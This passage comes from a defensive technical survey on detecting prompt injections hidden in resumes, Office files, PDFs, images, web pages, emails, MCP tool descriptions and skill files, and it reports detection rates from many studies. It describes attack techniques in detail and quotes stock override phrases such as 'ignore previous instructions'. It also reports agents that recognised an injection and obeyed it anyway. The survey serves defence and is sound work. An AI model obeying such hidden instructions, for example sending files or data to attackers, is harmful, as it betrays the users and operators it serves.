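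Zhang and colleagues' figures support an estimate of about 1%, but don't quite establish 1% as a lower bound. They call it one because the detector must miss some cases. Among the 62,029 resumes that both detectors processed, the rules flagged 793, but the hand checks suggest that the two detectors together found only about 724 real cases. Both may have missed others, and a clean sample of 100 is too small to rule that out.

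In the older collection, between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes had hidden text in each half-year from late 2019 to late 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The early cases were mostly hidden keywords, presumably aimed at older software that matched words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either idea. Applicants may also have switched to methods that the detector misses. In the matching product, the number of manipulated resumes kept growing even as the rate fell, because more people applied.

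The study didn't test whether hidden text helps applicants. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten made-up applicants for an IT support job. When the applicants were equally qualified, adding one sentence of praise to a resume moved it up an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Adding an instruction to rate the candidate above all others moved it up 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit almost disappeared once about 80% of the applicants used the trick.

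If only 1% of real applicants hide text, they do so under the conditions where it helps most. However, Baxi and colleagues deliberately used text that added no qualifications, so they didn't measure how well a hidden list of skills works. Both models are also well behind current ones.

### Content that never appears on the page

Document properties, comments and speaker notes don't appear on the normal page, so there is no rendered area to compare with their text. A defender has to check these fields separately, starting by finding out which of them reach the model.

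*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tests which hidden content in Microsoft Office files ends up in the extracted text. Li put a unique marker in each place where a file could hold text, ran the file through ten common extractors and searched the output for the markers. Nineteen kinds of hidden content appeared in the output of at least one extractor. One popular extractor, markitdown, included nine kinds from PowerPoint files, among them speaker notes, hidden slides and image descriptions. Any defender can repeat this test on their own system in an afternoon.

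Simply flagging every file with hidden content won't work, because ordinary files have so much of it. Li counted several kinds in 2,229 files from government collections:

| File type | Hidden content | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | Speaker notes | 71% |
| PowerPoint | Text outside the slide | 5% |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% |
| Excel | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| Excel | Cell comment | 5% |
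| Excel | Hidden row | 5% |

A better approach is to pass on only the fields the task needs. A program that scores CVs doesn't need document properties, but one that summarises presentations may well need speaker notes. Any field that stays should go through the same text checks as the rest of the document.

Tracked changes can make the extracted text differ from the visible page. Word normally shows insertions, but Li found that extractors can drop them, so the model may not receive text that a person can read. Deleted words stay in the file until someone accepts the change, and an extractor may pass them to the model even if the reader no longer sees them.

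Image files have their own metadata, such as captions and camera details. A model that receives only the pixels never gets these fields, but an agent that opens the file with other software might read them. Copying only the pixels into a new file leaves the metadata out.

### Images that change when resized

The image a model receives may also differ from the one the user saw, because many systems shrink large images first. The software calculates each new pixel from several old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who adjusts the pixels with the most weight can make text appear in the small image that nobody would notice in the large one.

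Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this on several products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and the command-line tool Gemini CLI. In the Gemini CLI test, an innocent-looking picture led the agent to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The agent was set to approve its own actions, so the user had no chance to stop it. Vertex AI Studio showed users the original picture but gave the model a scaled-down copy.

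The attack depends on the exact method used to shrink the image, but Trail of Bits could identify a product's method by sending it test patterns, so switching to another method is a weak defence. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload size instead of shrinking images, or at least showing users the image the model will receive. A defender who uses OCR should also run it on that image, since the original may contain nothing suspicious.

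### What weakens the comparison

Detectors can treat text as visible even when people would struggle to notice it. The OCR program that Murray used could read text one shade off white, which no person would notice, so the comparison treated it as visible. PhantomLint now blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. The resume detector has a similar problem, because text just above its thresholds can still be very hard to notice. Raising the thresholds would catch more of this text but also flag more pale headings and footers.

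Tiny text can defeat a careless version of this comparison. Li's defence, Prism, uses the Office format's own rules to work out what a file displays, and renders only the parts that the rules don't settle. Text half a point high got past the rules. It also got past a rendering check that converted the file to PDF and read the PDF's text layer, which contains the text whether or not anyone can see it. Prism's normal rendering check reads an image of the page instead, but Li hasn't yet tested it on text this small.

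Altered fonts, which *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) proposed for hiding prompts, are harder to spot because they leave no faint or small text on the page. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used them to test AI peer reviewers with papers that appeared to contain harmless text, such as a copyright notice, but whose stored characters spelled out an instruction. The four measurements in the resume study would probably all be normal for such a paper. OCR should expose the mismatch, because it would read the notice while the extractor returned the instruction. Murray tested only a simpler font that drew every character as a blank, so OCR still needs testing on fonts that display different text.

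OCR also makes mistakes, especially with formulas, small print and unfamiliar alphabets. A defender who allows for these mistakes by ignoring differences of a word or two can miss a change that matters. Li hid the letters "un" in front of the visible word "authorized". Across eight assistants and coding agents, 61% of attempts produced an answer based on "unauthorized" with no warning about the mismatch.

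A larger problem is that different extractors can produce different text from the same PDF. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its page, and tested them on 16 programs. All were vulnerable, Adobe Acrobat to the fewest methods (9) and PDFium to the most (22). In March 2026 tests of seven commercial AI services, between 12 and 21 of the methods worked on each service at least once in ten tries. Results for the same model also varied by service, with GPT-5.4 vulnerable to 21 methods through OpenAI's own service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. A defender should therefore compare the page with the exact text that the model will receive.

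### Text that goes missing or changes

PhantomLint looks only for words in the extracted text that are missing from the page. Leaving visible words out of the extracted text can be just as harmful. Li made a pump manual whose footer gave a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Some extractors ignore footers, so a model could summarise the manual without mentioning the limit.

Li also made a spreadsheet that displayed a total of $1,000 but stored it as 1,000,000, using an ordinary Excel feature for showing figures in thousands. The file contained no hidden sentence or instruction. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the larger number, and the spreadsheet misled seven of the eight assistants and agents in at least nine of ten trials.

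Word order can change too. One of Li's slides read "Contractor indemnifies Client", but some extractors returned "Client indemnifies Contractor". A program that only compares lists of words would find no difference. A thorough comparison therefore has to run in both directions and check numbers and word order.

Prism handles many of these cases. Li tried it on 28 further documents that hid text, left text out or changed its meaning. Three models answered wrongly all 84 times when given ordinary extracted text, and never when given Prism's version. The rules take about half a millisecond per document, while rendering takes about 12 seconds. Prism wrongly flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%, though several of these contained text that a reader couldn't see.

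### Giving the model the page instead

Another option is to give the model only images of the pages, so that hidden text never reaches it. Liu and Ming think Gemini's web chat was doing this with short PDFs, because none of their 25 tricks worked on documents of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 worked, apparently because the service had switched to extracting text, perhaps to save money, without notifying the user. Anyone relying on this defence should test it with long documents.

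Using images doesn't fully solve the problem either. They take more resources to process than text, and as Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out, an attack can also be in the pixels.

A faster approach is to look for suspicious structures in the file and run OCR only on files that have them. Liu and Ming's scanner checks a PDF's structure in under 0.3 seconds, compared with over 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. Its rules for hidden text flagged 0.48% of 5,000 PDFs from the web, but its font rules flagged 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers, so a font warning alone is weak evidence of an attack.

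### Hidden text with a good reason

Hidden text often helps readers, like the searchable text layer in a scanned PDF. A rule that flags all invisible text would flag every PDF with such a layer, but a comparison with OCR should pass these files because the same words are visible in the scan. The comparison would still count image descriptions for blind readers as hidden, because they don't appear on the page.

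Some people also hide text as a trap. Murray, for example, found a phrase planted in a preprint to catch reviewers using chatbots. A conference could plant a similar phrase in every paper it sends out. PhantomLint would be right to flag this text as a hidden prompt, but an editor who rejected the paper for it might be punishing someone for trying to catch cheating. The detector should therefore report the exact words and their location, so that a person can judge their purpose.

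## Screening web pages, emails and response headers

A defender can also compare what a person sees on a web page with what software extracts from it, but a web page has more places for unseen text than a PDF. In 2025, the security team at the browser company Brave demonstrated the danger on Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, by putting instructions in white text and HTML comments. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a user only had to ask for a summary of the page for the agent to open banking sites or fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

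A defender can use a browser to get the colour, size and position of every piece of text on a web page, so finding most hidden text doesn't require OCR.

### Places that browsers never display

When a browser asks for a page, the server sends a response with two parts. The *response headers* are short fields with technical details, such as the type of file. The *body* is the page itself, usually in HTML. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched over a billion responses and confirmed 15,387 injections:

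| Carrier | Ordinary use | Injections | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response headers | Technical details | 7,887 | List unfamiliar header names and any value that reads like a sentence |
| Structured data | Facts about the page for search engines | 1,996 | Parse the data and read every text value |
| Comments | Developers' notes | 675 | Extract them from the HTML, scripts and style sheets |
| Meta tags and titles | Page descriptions and link previews | 221 | Read every name and value |
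| Page elements and their attributes | The page's text, image descriptions, form fields | 4,608 | Load the page in a browser and test each element |

About 70% of the injections were in headers, structured data, comments or metadata, none of which appears on the page.

Two header names, X-AI and X-LLM, accounted for 96% of the header cases. A filter for those names would be easy to write, but a site could easily avoid it by using almost any other name. Checking whether headers reach the model at all is more useful. A model that receives only the page's text never gets them, and few tasks need them.

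Attributes are values attached to an element, such as an image's alternative text or a label for screen readers. Software that reduces a page to plain text often drops them, but an agent that reads the raw HTML receives them all. Messaging apps and social networks build link previews from a page's metadata, so an instruction in that metadata may reach an AI system that never opened the page.

### Text hidden by style rules

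Ordinary page text is harder to check because the rule that hides it may be in a separate style sheet or apply to a larger block that contains it. The HTML alone therefore doesn't show whether the text is hidden, but a program can read each element's *computed style*, the final result of all the rules, from the browser.

Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for its scripts to finish, found the suspicious text and ran these tests:

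| Test | Flagged when | Injections | Harmless text that may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display and visibility | The computed style switches the element off | 281 | Closed menus and tabs |
| Element size | Width or height is 1 pixel or less | 851 | Labels for screen readers |
| Clipping | The style cuts the element's visible area away | 108 | Labels for screen readers |
| Font size | 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | Little |
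| Contrast | The ratio of text to background is below 4.5 | 2,397 | Pale captions |
| Opacity | The element is fully transparent | 20 | Text that fades in |
| Off-screen position | A large negative offset moves the text away | 20 | Skip links for keyboard users |
| Visible window | The text is outside the part of the page on screen | 1,802 | Anything further down the page |
| What lies on top | Another element covers the text | 1,860 | Text behind a cookie banner |
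| Layer order | The element sits behind the page's other layers | 29 | Decorative text |

The contrast test uses a standard formula from web accessibility guidelines:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ the brightness of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white scores 21 and white on white scores 1. The threshold of 4.5 is the guidelines' minimum for comfortable reading, so it is much too strict for detecting invisible text. A mid-grey caption on white can score below 3 and still be easy to see. A lower threshold would give fewer false alarms but would miss some text that is merely hard to notice. If the background is a photograph, there is no single colour to compare, so the program has to measure the pixels around the text.

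To check whether another element covers the text, the program queries the browser for the topmost element at several points inside the text. It should close any cookie banner first. To check whether the text is off the page, it should compare the text's coordinates with the whole scrollable page rather than the part on screen.

Of the 2,939 page-text injections that were still there when the researchers looked, the study classed 92% as hidden, but the true share is likely to be lower. Its test for text outside the visible window flagged injections on 131 of the 139 hosts (site addresses such as www.example.org) where the study found hidden page text, and it probably caught some text that a reader could scroll to. This doesn't affect the 70% of injections in places that browsers never display.

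Most hidden injections triggered several of the ten tests. The tests produced 8,726 hits for 2,703 injections, or about three each, so a program that ran only a few tests would still catch many injections.

### Legitimate hidden text

Hidden text is normal on the web, and a filter that flagged every hidden element would flag most modern sites. A drop-down menu is in the page before anyone opens it. A button that shows only a magnifying glass usually has an invisible "Search" label, often in a clipped box one pixel across. Forms contain hidden security tokens.

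Detectors based on language models also have trouble with harmless markup. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set of 14,719 pages, with harmless comments, data attributes, accessibility text and form tokens added to both attacked and clean pages. Detectors averaged about 90% accuracy on pages with none of these extras and about 81% on pages with three. Further extras made little difference. Only 44 pages had no extras, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

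Purpose and length help distinguish legitimate hidden text from hidden instructions. A menu becomes visible when someone clicks on it, and a screening program can check this by clicking on it too. Screen-reader labels are usually a few words describing the control beside them. A hidden paragraph that addresses an AI system fits neither pattern, which is a reason to look more closely. These checks won't catch everything, because an attacker can write a short instruction or put one in a menu.

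Deleting all hidden text would also hinder the agent, which may need invisible labels to identify what buttons do. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search web content before answering, covers hidden spans, off-screen text, alternative text and screen-reader labels. Cleaning the HTML and Unicode made models follow fewer planted instructions, but according to the paper, it may lower recall, which probably means the system finds less of the relevant material.

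### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues relied mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They gathered known injection phrases from research papers and security reports, then swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 search phrases. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to search each page for all of these phrases in a single pass. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines.

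These searches produced 31,206 candidates. The researchers accepted every match in a header, because such phrases have no ordinary use there, and reviewed the rest by hand, grouping similar cases. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. In Common Crawl, only 43% of the matches were real injections, and the others were mostly tutorials, documentation and articles about prompt injection. An alert from a phrase search therefore has to be checked in context.

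Confirmed injections appeared on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about one in 124,000. The 15,387 injections came from 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. A defender could block most of the injections the study found with a short list of patterns.

Relying on a phrase search alone would be a mistake because it finds only explicit wording. The study probably missed paraphrases, most instructions in other languages, text inside images, and pages that a server shows only to AI agents. It reports that 99% of injections tried to override the model's task, but this result was close to guaranteed because many of the search phrases were variants of "ignore previous instructions".

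*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more varied attacks with a different collection method, which started from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A language-model classifier and 25 text patterns picked out candidates, and three models voted on whether each page contained a real injection. The resulting benchmark has 38,675 attacked pages, of which 32,187 carry injections from live websites. Nearly all the attacks are still direct orders, but only 11% are of the "ignore previous instructions" type, while 25% give the model a new role.

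### Who adds these instructions and why

In Common Crawl, site operators had written 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material that sites host for others, such as job adverts, and under 2% were in comments and other posts by users. Khodayari and colleagues sorted all the injections by purpose, allowing more than one label each:

| Purpose | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
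| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random or endless output |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Don't train on this page or reuse personal details |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | Include a set phrase in the answer |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Recommend a product or cite this page |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

The study calls disruption an attack, though attack and protest can be hard to tell apart. One notice told models to return random numbers and then set out terms for anyone training on the site. Such text seems more likely to come from a site owner annoyed by scrapers than from a criminal. Other instructions have a practical use in detecting bots, such as job adverts that ask any AI writing an application to begin with a phrase that identifies it as an AI.

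Data theft was very rare in the sample, but it may not be rare everywhere. Someone trying to steal data has more reason than a protester to avoid familiar phrases and to hide the page from public crawlers.

Many of the injections had been online for a long time. The researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. But about a third of the injections found in page text in October 2025 had gone by January 2026. Job adverts expire and forms change, whereas a header can stay in a server's settings for years, so a list of known bad pages would go out of date fastest for injections in page text.

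### Two counts of headers

In October 2026 Signals Corps scanned 217 million responses and counted 30 sites with injection attempts in their headers. Khodayari and colleagues counted about 1,640 hosts, and most of the difference probably comes from where each group looked.

Common Crawl finds pages mainly through links, site maps and feeds. Censys and Shodan contact internet addresses directly, so they also find servers that no page links to. Because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan for injection phrases, nearly every result was a match. Only 285 hosts in Common Crawl had an injection of any kind, so at least 1,355 of the 1,640 hosts with injections in their response headers must have come from Censys or Shodan.

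A single template may account for most of those. The X-LLM header appeared on 1,017 hosts and a template with instructions to repeat one fixed string endlessly appeared on 1,018, so the two are probably the same text. A thousand servers with an identical header could easily belong to one operator or run the same software, in which case the count would reflect one person's decision.

The difference shrinks further after adjusting for scale. At the rate Signals Corps found, 1.2 billion responses would include about 166 affected sites, which is compatible with the limit of 285 from Common Crawl. The comparison is rough, because the number of sites isn't proportional to the number of pages, and the two projects may have defined an attempt differently. For an agent that follows links and search results, the lower count is probably the better guide.

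### Hidden text in emails

Most emails are written in HTML, so the checks used for web pages also apply to them. Email is riskier in one respect, because anyone can send a message to an inbox that an AI assistant summarises.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The message looked like internal correspondence. It had the same sender and recipient address and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a message by its source. The visible text gave the password for a protected attachment, and a hidden instruction could make an AI assistant describe the message as genuine or urgent. A user who had overlooked the email might then open it on the assistant's advice.

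Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden block telling the assistant to add a priority task to change the supplier's payment details. The company listed four common ways of hiding such text: HTML comments, style rules, zero-width characters and Base64, which writes any data as letters and digits. It didn't say how widespread the campaign was or how often assistants followed the instructions.

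Base64 in an email is not suspicious in itself, because email software routinely uses it to send attachments and text in non-Latin alphabets. A scanner should first decode whatever the message declares as Base64, then look for any long encoded strings that remain in the text. Many emails contain both plain-text and HTML versions. The recipient may see one while the assistant reads the other, so the scanner should compare them.

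Preview lines are the most common false alarm. Marketers often put a hidden sentence at the top of an email so that it appears beside the subject in the inbox. Like an injection, it is invisible in the open message, and some senders pad it with invisible characters to keep other text out of the preview. A short hidden line at the top is usually harmless if it advertises the message's contents rather than containing instructions for the reader's assistant. Hidden characters may also have nothing to do with AI. When Microsoft searched for tag characters, it found ordinary phishing.

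### Plain text, markup or screenshots

The form in which a model receives a page affects whether it obeys hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. One form, the *raw response*, included the headers. Another, the *snapshot*, was a structured text outline of the displayed page, produced by the browser-automation tool Playwright.

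| Form | Model obeyed | Trial failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The three smallest models did worst, obeying 8% of the time when given plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models. The researchers think HTML helps because it shows that the text was in a comment or an invisible block. Plain text removes those clues, as it did with Saxton's bin page.

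HTML and raw responses look safer than they are because they were often too long for the model to process, so the trial failed before the model could obey any instructions. Excluding failed trials raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. The snapshot is better evidence because so few of its trials failed.

Another explanation is that some forms of the page leave the injection out. Text in a header can't reach a model that receives only the page's words, and a snapshot may omit elements that the browser doesn't display. If so, the snapshot protected the model partly by removing the attack, which is just as useful to a defender. The 3.9% rate is then probably too low for injections that survive the conversion to plain text.

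Screenshots leave out headers, comments and switched-off elements too, but they make visible attacks harder to detect. Chen and colleagues stored every page in their benchmark as HTML, as Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), as an *accessibility tree* (the outline a browser gives to screen readers) and as a screenshot. Each attacked page has a clean twin, so recall can be worked out from the published accuracy and false-positive rates. The table gives recall, then the false-positive rate:

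| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1% | 94% / 7% | 92% / 6% | 93% / 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14% | 97% / 15% | 96% / 14% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4% | 77% / 4% | 77% / 5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% / 46% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 26% | 83% / 28% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. The researchers trained both on other pages from the same benchmark, which gives them an advantage over the general models. Some models do poorly on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, caught about 95% of attacks in HTML but only about 25% in screenshots.

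Different forms also expose different attacks. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks from its best single input form and 88% when a flag on any of the three text forms counted as a detection. False alarms would also add up across forms.

It seems best to check the headers and HTML first, while they still contain evidence of hidden content, and then give the model a snapshot or accessibility tree. Plain text is reasonable for a small model that can't handle more, but only after the hidden elements have been removed. Screenshots suit tasks that depend on layout, and need a detector that can read images well.

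### What detectors catch, by carrier

None of these benchmarks gives recall for each carrier. The closest figures are in the original BrowseSafe study, which averaged the results of more than 20 detector configurations. It used *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of clean pages that a detector correctly passes:

| Where the injection was | Attacked pages | Balanced accuracy |
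|---|---|---|
| Hidden form field | 104 | 91.6% |
| Data attribute | 276 | 91.6% |
| HTML comment | 127 | 90.9% |
| Text hidden by style rules | 169 | 87.4% |
| Image descriptions and labels | 105 | 86.8% |
| Visible paragraph | 1,028 | About 75% |

If every row used the same clean pages, a 16-point gap in balanced accuracy means a gap of about 33 points in recall, so detectors found a much larger share of the hidden injections than of the visible ones.

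Hidden injections may have been easier to detect because of their wording rather than their carrier. The researchers inserted them as blunt text, but had a language model rewrite visible paragraphs so that the attack blended in. Elsewhere in the study, balanced accuracy was 85% for direct commands and 75% for disguised ones. *WAInjectBench*, another benchmark for web agents, also found that detectors handle explicit attacks well but subtle ones poorly. An attacker who hid a subtle instruction in a comment might therefore evade detection more often than the table suggests.

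Overall, PromptGuard-2, a small model built to detect such attacks, caught about 22% of them, while GPT-5 caught 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 80%. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues trained their own detector, which caught 84% with few false alarms. Half the test pages contained attacks, so that detector's precision would be much lower on the real web, where attacks are rare.

BrowseSafe++ is newer and mostly uses real attacks, but it is a weaker test of hidden-text detection. Every injection had to appear in all four forms of the page, including the screenshot, so a detector could score well and still miss text that never appears on screen. Only about 8% of the attacked pages have a label such as "HTML comment" or "hidden text". On the rest, the injections are mostly in paragraphs, user posts, shared documents and messages.

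A model can flag an attack and still follow it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page in a separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. The tests counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, such as a change of tone. The original injections achieved the attacker's full goal on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. Using a separate detector to block the page before the agent reads it is safer than relying on the agent to act on what it detects.

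Trained detectors also do worse on carriers missing from their training data. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues retrained their detector several times, each time leaving out certain websites, types of attack or placements of the instruction on the page. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was normally 0.91. It was 0.94 on unfamiliar websites, 0.86 on unfamiliar types of attack and 0.79 on unfamiliar placements. Because new placements reduced the score most, the list of carriers needs regular updating, along with the training data.

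## Checking tool descriptions, skill files and chat markers

Agents also read text about their tools. This text usually comes from whoever built the tool, and the agent often receives it before the user types anything. A detector that checks only the user's messages will miss it.

### How an agent learns what its tools do

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A *client* in the user's software requests a list of tools from the *server* that offers them. Under the MCP specification, each tool on the list has a name, a schema that sets out its parameters, and usually a description in ordinary language. According to *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of attacks through these descriptions, the agent loads them into its context or system prompt before the user asks a question. A typical client shows the user the tool names and sometimes the descriptions once,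 in an approval window, but sends the full text to the model on every turn, according to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026).

*Tool poisoning* means planting an instruction in a tool's description. Suppose a user installs a weather tool and later asks the agent to summarise a file. The weather tool's description could contain an instruction to use a different, trustworthy tool to send the file to a stranger. The user's message and the file are harmless, and the agent never has to call the weather tool.

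*Skills* create a similar problem. A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, usually named SKILL.md, and often some scripts. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in three stages. The agent reads a short header when a session starts, reads the rest of the instructions when a request matches the header, and then runs any scripts the instructions call for. A scan of the header alone would miss most of what the agent may later read or run.

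### Approving a tool and checking for changes

A defender can check tools and skills in four steps:

1. **Scan every field at installation.** For a tool, this means its name, its description, and the notes, default values and permitted values of each parameter. For a skill, it means every file in the folder. The scan should start with the check for invisible characters. It should also reject a tool whose name is already in use, because MCP asks for unique names only within one server.
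2. **Show the approver the full text.** This should be the exact text that the model will receive, including comments, with invisible characters shown as visible codes.
3. **Record a cryptographic hash.** A hash function turns text of any length into a short value. Changing even one letter gives a different value, and finding two texts with the same value is practically impossible.
4. **Ask again when the text changes.** The client computes the hash each time it loads the tool or skill. If the value differs from the stored one, the client blocks the tool and shows the approver what changed.

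| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scan at installation | Direct orders, invisible characters, copied tool names | Harmful text worded as an ordinary policy |
| Show the full text | Comments and anything else the approval window leaves out | Text that looks reasonable or is too long to read carefully |
| Record a hash and ask again | A harmless description that later becomes a harmful one | Text that was harmful from the start, and instructions in a tool's results |

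It's best to hash each tool separately, so that adding a tool doesn't force the user to approve all the old ones again. The client also has to save the hashes between sessions. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined twelve configurations for building agents, mostly software frameworks, and found that each fetches the tool list at most once per session, so a hash kept only in memory would have nothing to be compared with.

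For a skill, the hash should cover the scripts as well as SKILL.md, but it can't cover anything the skill downloads. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 607 of them required the user or agent to install a fake "prerequisite" first. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the skill.

A harmful description written in plain language can pass all four steps. For example, a document tool's description might say that it keeps a backup copy with an outside service. This could be a useful feature or a way to steal documents. A scanner finds no suspicious phrase, an approver sees a sensible sentence and the hash never changes. The approver has to judge whether the tool needs to send the document anywhere to do its job, and the description alone may not provide enough information to decide.

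### Why clients don't do this already

Rashidi tested eight ways of planting text in a tool's details, including its description, parameters, name and error messages. All eight delivered the text to the model's input, and four got past a simple string-matching filter. Only one, which used tag characters, was also invisible in the approval view. The client never asked the user to approve a tool again after its definition changed. The results were the same with three separately developed server libraries, which suggests that the cause is the protocol rather than a bug in one product. Rashidi did not test whether a model obeyed the planted text.

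MCP lets a server notify the client when its list of tools changes. But as Rashidi points out, the notification is meant to let the client refresh an outdated list, not to let the user approve the new text. The specification's security advice for clients includes confirming sensitive operations and checking tool results, but not seeking approval for a changed description.

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of such weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the host application should protect users by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft and deepset replied that developers should connect only to servers they trust.

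Microsoft's argument is partly convincing, because a malicious server can already misuse anything the agent sends it. However, a poisoned description can also give that server access to files and accounts that the agent reaches through other tools. Developers who want the four checks will probably have to add them themselves. Some scanners can help. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes one called MCP-Scan, which scans descriptions and *pins* trusted tools so that later changes can be detected.

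### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* tested tool poisoning with the real tools of 45 MCP servers. The most vulnerable agent followed the planted instructions over 72% of the time, and no agent refused more than 3% of the time.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in July 2026, combining 12 agent configurations, 18 models and 45 attacks. Each agent could access a harmless server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was always harmless. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a tool call the attacker wanted, such as one aimed at the attacker's address, or if the attacker's address received a request.

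Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs (22.9%). The secret reached the attacker's address in 255 runs (about 2.8%). This second figure probably understates the danger, because in half of the successful attacks the agent called a dummy tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but sent nothing on. A real attacker's tool could have completed the request.

The choice of model mattered most. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the attack in 1.5% of runs and explicitly refused it in 42%, far above the highest refusal rate in *MCPTox*. Newer models may be better at recognising these attacks in general, or they may have learned the published examples that Shaikh and Montaruli drew on. However, in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt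 injection and still made the call.

None of the twelve configurations inspected the descriptions. The framework usually made little difference to the overall rate, which was between 23.4% and 26.1% for nine of the twelve. One of the exceptions, Pydantic AI, had a rate of 16.6% because it refuses duplicate tool names, which 14 of the 45 attacks used. This rule wasn't designed to defend against poisoning, but other frameworks could easily copy it.

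The wording and form of the instruction also affected success. Attacks that wrote the instruction in Chinese or German and presented it as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time. Instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs. An attacker may therefore do better with a visible description that sounds official than with one hidden from the approver.

### What a description scanner catches

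Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that flags a description if it contains a command followed by a tool name or web address, contains encoded text, such as Base64, or is longer than 500 characters.

| Rule | Attacks caught (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Order followed by a tool name or address | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| Over 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
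| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The first rule caught every attack the scanner found. The encoding rule caught none because the encoded attacks used a letter-substitution code it didn't cover. Some of the 25 missed attacks put the instruction outside the description, for example in a tool's results. The rest used another language, invisible characters or a file path, or worded the instruction as a policy.

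Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that sensibly told the model to use a related tool instead. The false-positive rate was 7.2%, and agents often have many tools. With 50 harmless tools, the scanner would raise between three and four false alarms on average. A person could manage that many in a single review at installation, but they would be irritating if the scanner blocked tools automatically.

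### Scanning skill files

Skill scanners have a harder job because they have to judge instructions and code together. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they had generated, and 4,000 popular skills presumed harmless. Recall ranged from 8.7% to 98.4%. The table gives separate recall figures for attacks in code and attacks in written instructions:

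| Scanner | Recall, code | Recall, instructions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

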